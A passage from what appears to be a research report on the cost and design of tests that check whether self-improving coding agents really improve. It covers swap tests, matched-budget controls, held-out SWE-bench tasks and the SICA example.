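| Repeated runs | Two more full runs, with each final agent tested on 100 tasks | $14,400 | A gain from the method, as well as from one agent |
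| Matched-budget control | Three runs that spend the same money without recursion | $21,000, plus tests | A gain that comes from the loop |
| Swap test | Two improvers, 16 runs each | $224,000 | A better improver |
| Repeated swap tests | Three improvers, about 48 runs each | $1 million | Compounding over two successive gains |

The task counts for the reference agent and the rivals are based on two agents' results differing on a fifth of the tasks, and on a target of an 80% chance of a clear result. The number of runs for the swap test is based on a difference between improvers as large as the typical variation between runs. If the difference were twice as large, about a quarter as many runs would be enough. Shorter runs or a cheaper model would also reduce the costs, but tests that require many runs would still cost far more than tests of finished agents.

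Three runs are enough to show that a gain can recur, but not to estimate the average gain precisely. The matched-budget control also needs more than three runs per arm unless the loop's advantage is large. The order also explains much of the census, in which half of the 90 studies claim that gains accumulate. Testing that claim takes only a few extra evaluations, while testing a claim about the improver takes many new runs. Even a small test of the improver takes a lot of compute. Srikanth and colleagues used 300 steps for their inconclusive swap test, three times as many as for their main run.

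For SICA, the first comparison would have cost about 6% of the run's budget. SWE-bench Verified had 450 tasks that the run never used, and 100 of them would have been more than enough to confirm a gain of 34 points. The reference agent would have cost about a third as much as the run, but it would have needed 630 tasks, so some would have had to come from the full SWE-bench.

Before the run starts, researchers should set aside the held-out tasks and arrange to save every improver with its code and notes, so that someone can run a swap test later without repeating the original run. Where extra runs already exist, testing their final agents takes only a few evaluations. Researchers who can do only one run can still make a useful claim about the agent it produces if they plan for the held-out test and the reference agent from the start.
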